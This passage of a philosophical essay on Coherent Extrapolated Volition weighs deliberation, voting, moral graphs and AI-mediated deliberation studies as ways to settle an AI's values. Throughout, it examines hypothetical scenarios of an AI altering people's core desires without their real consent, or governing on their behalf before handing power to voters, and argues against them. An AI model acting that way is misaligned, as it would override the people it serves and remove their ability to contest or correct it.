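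The reply helps with checking whether an AI obeys the constraints, but much less with choosing them. Whether an AI has told the truth and whether Ines has consented are matters of fact, but someone still has to decide whether an AI may ever tell a kind lie and whether Ines's consent is required. Kazeev and Phan concede that their choice of external benchmarks is itself tied to a tradition, though they think AI developers have already accepted it in practice.

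This is a weak argument for CEV, because its defenders also have to choose whom to count and how to idealise them. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that combining people's views cannot avoid such moral commitments and only moves them elsewhere, often out of sight. (This is Kevin Baum, not Seth Baum.) A published list of constraints at least lets people see what the designers have chosen.

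Kazeev and Phan want developers to publish each version of the floor with reasons, so that researchers, regulators and affected communities can challenge it. They see no need for a new institution, because they think benchmarks, audits and safety institutes already govern the floor in practice. Ines could send those bodies a complaint, but nothing in the proposal would oblige them to act on it.

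## Actual deliberation and ratification as an alternative

Instead of estimating what Ines and everyone else would want, the AI's builders could give them information and time to think, then ask them. Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that even if someone discovered the true moral theory, evidence and reasoning probably wouldn't convince everybody, because thoughtful people disagree about values. Building the theory into a powerful AI would then impose it on those who rejected it. Gabriel therefore looks for fair ways to choose an AI's principles, including a democratic process of discussion and voting. Such a process can show both that a principle is justified and that people have "actively endorsed" it. He thinks this endorsement makes the principle binding in a way it otherwise wouldn't be.

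CEV can at most provide a justification for changing what people want. Even if it predicted perfectly that people would approve of a change, they would still not have approved it, which is the same problem that hypothetical consent failed to solve.

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* extends the argument to an AI that could foresee every reaction to its own decisions. The paper treats legitimacy as a limit on what the AI may do, rather than a benefit to weigh against efficiency. In a working legal order, people affected by a decision can contribute information that only they have, demand reasons and contest the outcome. Contributing information matters less if the AI can predict everything, since it would already have that information, but demanding reasons and contesting the outcome still matter. If an AI could predict every jury's verdict, a court that used those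 predictions instead of holding trials would convict the same people, but the defendants would never hear the case against them or be able to answer it.

Taking part matters even more when the decision concerns people's desires. If Ines gave up her ambition after arguing about it for a year, she would have changed her own mind. If an AI predicted the outcome and made the change straight away, she would have the same desires without having changed her own mind.

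However, real voters have the faults that idealisation was supposed to remove. They believe false things and sometimes vote to oppress their neighbours. People who aren't born yet also have no vote. Gabriel himself warns against tying AI too closely to present morality, because earlier societies accepted serious injustices and ours may be doing the same. He also mentions the common view that majority voting respects autonomy, since more people live under rules they have endorsed. That is a good reason to prefer majority rule to minority rule, but it provides little guidance on what the majority may do to everybody else.

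Gabriel borrows from Rawls the idea that people should still endorse a principle after seeing it in practice. This is a sensible test for a tax or a privacy law, but not for a programme that removed people's ambition, because their later approval would show as little as the altered Marta's. People's endorsement of such a programme counts only if they give it beforehand.

### Living together without a shared goal

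In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Joel Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) object to looking for an idealised agreement at all. They take CEV to imply that people disagree about morality only because they misunderstand something, haven't had enough time to think, or have impulses that their best selves would reject. They think disagreements about fundamental values can survive correcting all of these. They follow the political theorist Michael Walzer, who denies that people build their moralities on a shared human core. People feel customs particular to their own culture as strongly as rules found in every culture, so a morality that pleased everyone would leave out much of what each person cares about.

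This is partly unfair to Yudkowsky, because CEV needs some overlap between people's wishes, not a single hidden goal. Leibo and colleagues' stronger point is that a society needs ways to handle the disagreements that remain. If half a town loves racing in the swimming pool and the other half hates it, an AI that waits for them to agree won't help them share the pool.

Leibo and colleagues suggest studying how courts, legislatures and everyday norms already let people live together without agreeing on what matters. Two people with different ideas of fairness can divide a cake by having one cut it and the other choose a piece. Dinner guests may avoid politics. Leibo and colleagues also want decisions about a shared AI to keep the losing side engaged in society, as well as satisfy a large group of winners. The town could hold races on Saturdays and keep rankings out of its schools without settling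 whether ambition is good.

An AI designed to support such norms would have less reason to change people's desires than one designed to find agreement, because the norms exist for people who disagree. But workable norms can be terrible, and may last only because the people they harm can't overturn them. Leibo and colleagues point out that societies once considered slavery appropriate. They also cite research showing that women volunteer for unrewarding tasks, and are asked to, more often than men.

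Norms also influence what people want. If everyone frowned at Ines whenever she won, her daughter might never take up racing, even though no AI had altered the daughter's mind. So people still need a way to tell a fair compromise from an entrenched injustice, and to tell whether someone has had a change of heart or given in to pressure.

### Recording the reasons for a change

A record of why people's values changed might help with this. Joe Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that the usual ways of representing values leave out the reasons behind them. A ranking of preferences can show that a man puts his career before his family, but not whether he does so out of ambition or because of social pressure. The rankings would change in the same way whether a society rejected slavery or lost interest in opera. Written principles can be too vague to guide decisions.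 An AI told only to "be helpful" can't tell from those words whether it should give a student the answers to a take-home exam.

Edelman and colleagues propose "thick" models of value, which specify what counts as a value and how values relate to one another, but not which values are correct. They compare this to a grammar, which restricts how people form sentences but leaves them free to choose what to say. Some of these models accept a new value only if it demonstrably improves on an old one, for example by correcting an error, filling a gap or resolving a conflict. Someone torn between honesty and tact might come to care about respect for the person she is talking to, and use that to decide when to put honesty first.

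Suppose Ines comes to care more about swimming well than about beating people. She explains that she had wanted to win because winning seemed to prove that she swam well, but then she noticed that beating weak opponents didn't prove this. Her new desire corrects a mistake in the old one. If a drug had dulled her ambition, she might have ended up with the same desires but couldn't have explained them this way. A thick model could record this difference, which a ranking of her preferences would leave out.

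The record would have to show the reasons that actually moved Marta at the time, because the altered Marta might sincerely repeat a flattering explanation that the AI had given her.

Someone must also decide whose reasons count. In the theories that Edelman and colleagues draw on, whether a change is an improvement depends on the point of view of the person who holds the value, or of the moral community. Slaveholders in 1800 could have found each other's reasons for their way of life convincing, as long as their community excluded the people they enslaved. Thick models would therefore need a way for everyone affected to challenge the record. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical and has few implementations.

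### What happens when people deliberate

Experiments on deliberation give some idea of how much people's views change when they know what they are taking part in. In *deliberative polling*, a well-established method devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, organisers survey a random sample of the public, give them balanced briefing material, bring them together to talk in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. At the first national poll of this kind, in Manchester in 1994, about 300 people spent a weekend discussing crime. The share who thought sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to fight crime fell from 57% to 38%. Fishkin and his colleagues linked such changes to what participants had learned. This fits the expectation behind CEV that knowing more changes people's minds, but whether prison works is a question about means rather than ends.

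*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Michael Henry Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI mediator on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. The researchers named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. In groups of about five, each member privately wrote an opinion on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The AI then drafted statements that it predicted the whole group would support. The members ranked these statements and criticised the top-ranked one, and the AI revised it.

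Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators by 56% to 44%, although the mediators were fellow participants with some training, not professionals. The discussions also brought the members of each group closer together. On average, the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question grew by about eight percentage points. This is a modest effect, equivalent to four people in every hundred changing sides. Among the first set of groups, unanimity rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. People who only read and rated one another's opinions moved no closer together.

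Participants reported no change in their view in 60.3% of cases. Those who did move were more likely to join the majority than the minority, so minorities tended to shrink even though the AI mediator's revised statements gave their opinions slightly more weight than their numbers would justify.

Tessler and colleagues also held a virtual citizens' assembly, in which 200 people representative of the UK population met online for an hour a week over three weeks. They all considered the same nine questions, and their views moved in a consistent direction on five of them.

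| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence was weaker for the last three, and views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no sign that a slant in the AI's statements had caused the shifts. Participants also knew that an algorithm had written those statements, whereas the Hong Kong chatbot's instructions were secret. But the assembly left out the fact-finding and expert testimony that such assemblies usually include, so it doesn't show how better information would have affected participants' views.

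The process was also rather solitary, and Tessler and colleagues accept that people who write privately to a mediator miss the chance to get to know one another. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of democracy. CEV's clause about growing up together depends on the kind of contact this experiment left out.

All these results concern opinions about policy. Someone can change her mind about prisons without caring any more or less about mercy. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) came closer to measuring core values in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They asked 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and political affiliation, how ChatGPT should answer a difficult question, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. A chatbot interviewed each participant. If someone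 answered with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", it asked what they would pay attention to in making such a choice, and which of those things they valued as ends in themselves. A participant might say that they would look for people with more life experience who could help the girl.

Participants then read short stories about imaginary people who moved from one value to another, and judged whether those people had become wiser. The researchers combined the answers into a "moral graph" of 85 values, with 100 links showing where most participants thought one value wiser than another in a particular situation. About 89% of participants considered the graph fair, even if their own value was not ranked first, and 70.3% said they had learned something about other people's values. A value from women who had considered an abortion rose towards the top of the ranking, although nobody had told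 the system to treat those women as experts.

This method is a promising way for people to compare values, but it doesn't show that deliberation changes their values. Half the participants finished in 15 minutes or less, and participants judged changes in fictional characters, not in themselves. GPT-4 also wrote each story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, so some of the agreement may reflect good storytelling.

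Later work has not filled the gap. Edelman and colleagues still used the moral graph as their main worked example in December 2025. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that there has been relatively little empirical work on how well language models support deliberation. None of these studies followed people for years to see whether they stopped valuing something they had cared about for its own sake. The studies give some support to letting informed citizens decide about prisons or asylum, but almost none to predictions about which core desires people would give up after enough discussion.

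### Extrapolation as advice

An AI could still work out what people would want under better conditions and offer the answer as advice. *Positive Alignment* distinguishes "consented guidance", in which people authorise a system to help them act on their own higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines or enforces those goals. Anthony could ask for help becoming kinder. Ines could ask what she would think about racing if she were better informed, and she would be free to ignore the answer.

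Advice lets people check the reasoning. If the AI tells Ines that her idealised self gave up racing because it was hurting her friendships, she can ask her friends. But she can't check this way if her idealised self is too distant from her for her to follow its reasons. The AI could only ask her to trust it, and her agreement would show that she trusted the AI, not that she had seen anything wrong with her ambition.

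An adviser can also end up making the decisions. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* describes radiologists who rely on an AI until they catch fewer of the errors it misses. They keep the authority to overrule it but gradually lose the skill. The same could happen to voters if an AI's forecasts of their considered opinions were nearly always right. It would help if people discussed a question among themselves before hearing the forecast, so that they had their own views to compare with it.

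Even proposals that start from people's actual judgements can end up relying on predictions. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya et al., 2023) proposes that powerful systems follow "the will of humanity", defined as every person's final, deliberate judgements about all possible futures. This definition avoids idealised selves, but nobody could ask eight billion people about every possible future, so someone would have to estimate most of the answers.

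Edelman and colleagues have a similar difficulty. They criticise AI representatives that extrapolate from people's past preferences, because such representatives lack accountability. Yet they want AI representatives that can respond to new situations faster than any poll, and they leave open how these would remain legitimate. Prediction may be acceptable when people can correct it later. If an AI representative wrongly approves a building permit, voters can complain and change its instructions, but they are much less likely to complain if the representative has changed what they want.

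Yudkowsky also hopes for a handover to direct voting once people have had time to grow up. Waiting makes some sense, because a frightened and badly informed public might vote for something disastrous in an emergency. But someone has to decide when people have grown up enough. If the AI decides, it would be governing on people's behalf, shaping how they mature, and also judging when they are ready to govern themselves.

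The handover would be more convincing if people could vote at fixed intervals on whether to end the AI's role, regardless of whether the AI considered them mature enough. But if the AI had changed people's core desires before the first free vote, that vote might only confirm the preferences it had given them. An AI that expects to hand over to voters therefore has a good reason to leave such changes until after the handover.

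### A vote of 90% to 10%

Suppose the handover has happened. The AI advises that people would be happier without the desire to outrank one another, and publishes its reasons, but changes nobody. Over the next two years, people discuss the proposal in local assemblies, hear from its critics and talk to volunteers who have tried the change. Of the world's roughly six billion adults, 90% then vote for the proposal and 10%, about 600 million people including Ines, vote against it.

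This procedure has much of what CEV lacks, because people know the reasons and could have said no. The vote can authorise the AI to offer the treatment to everyone free of charge, and it can take rankings out of public schools or end subsidies for competitive sport. But it doesn't authorise the AI to treat even the people who voted yes, because someone can want a treatment to be available without wanting it herself. The AI would need each person's separate agreement before treating her.

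It gives the AI even less authority over Ines. She may have to pay a tax she voted against, but she can still think it is unfair and try to persuade others to repeal it. A majority vote is easier to accept when the losers can try to win the next one. If the AI removed her ambition, she would lose her reason for opposing the decision to remove it.

The majority could reply that her refusal spoils the plan for everybody else. Perhaps 60% of people would take the treatment whatever others did, but the other 30% who voted yes would take it only if at least 95% of people did, because they fear being at the mercy of those who are still ambitious. Since 10% have refused, these 30% will refuse too, so only 60% will change and the majority will not get the world it voted for.

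That is a real loss. But the 30% fear how ambitious people might behave, and laws can deal with behaviour. They can break up monopolies, limit how long anyone holds office and punish bullying, and a very capable AI could help enforce them. If these laws proved too weak, the majority could make them stricter. This might be hard on Ines, but she could still say so. If some of the 30% simply dislike living alongside people who want to win, they have a much weaker claim, because Ines's wish does nothing to them.

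The vote also leaves out children. If the AI doesn't alter them and their parents raise them in the ordinary way, many will probably grow up with the old desire and see what happened to the adults who gave it up. A second vote twenty years later could include them. Their opinion would be better evidence than the treated adults' opinion.
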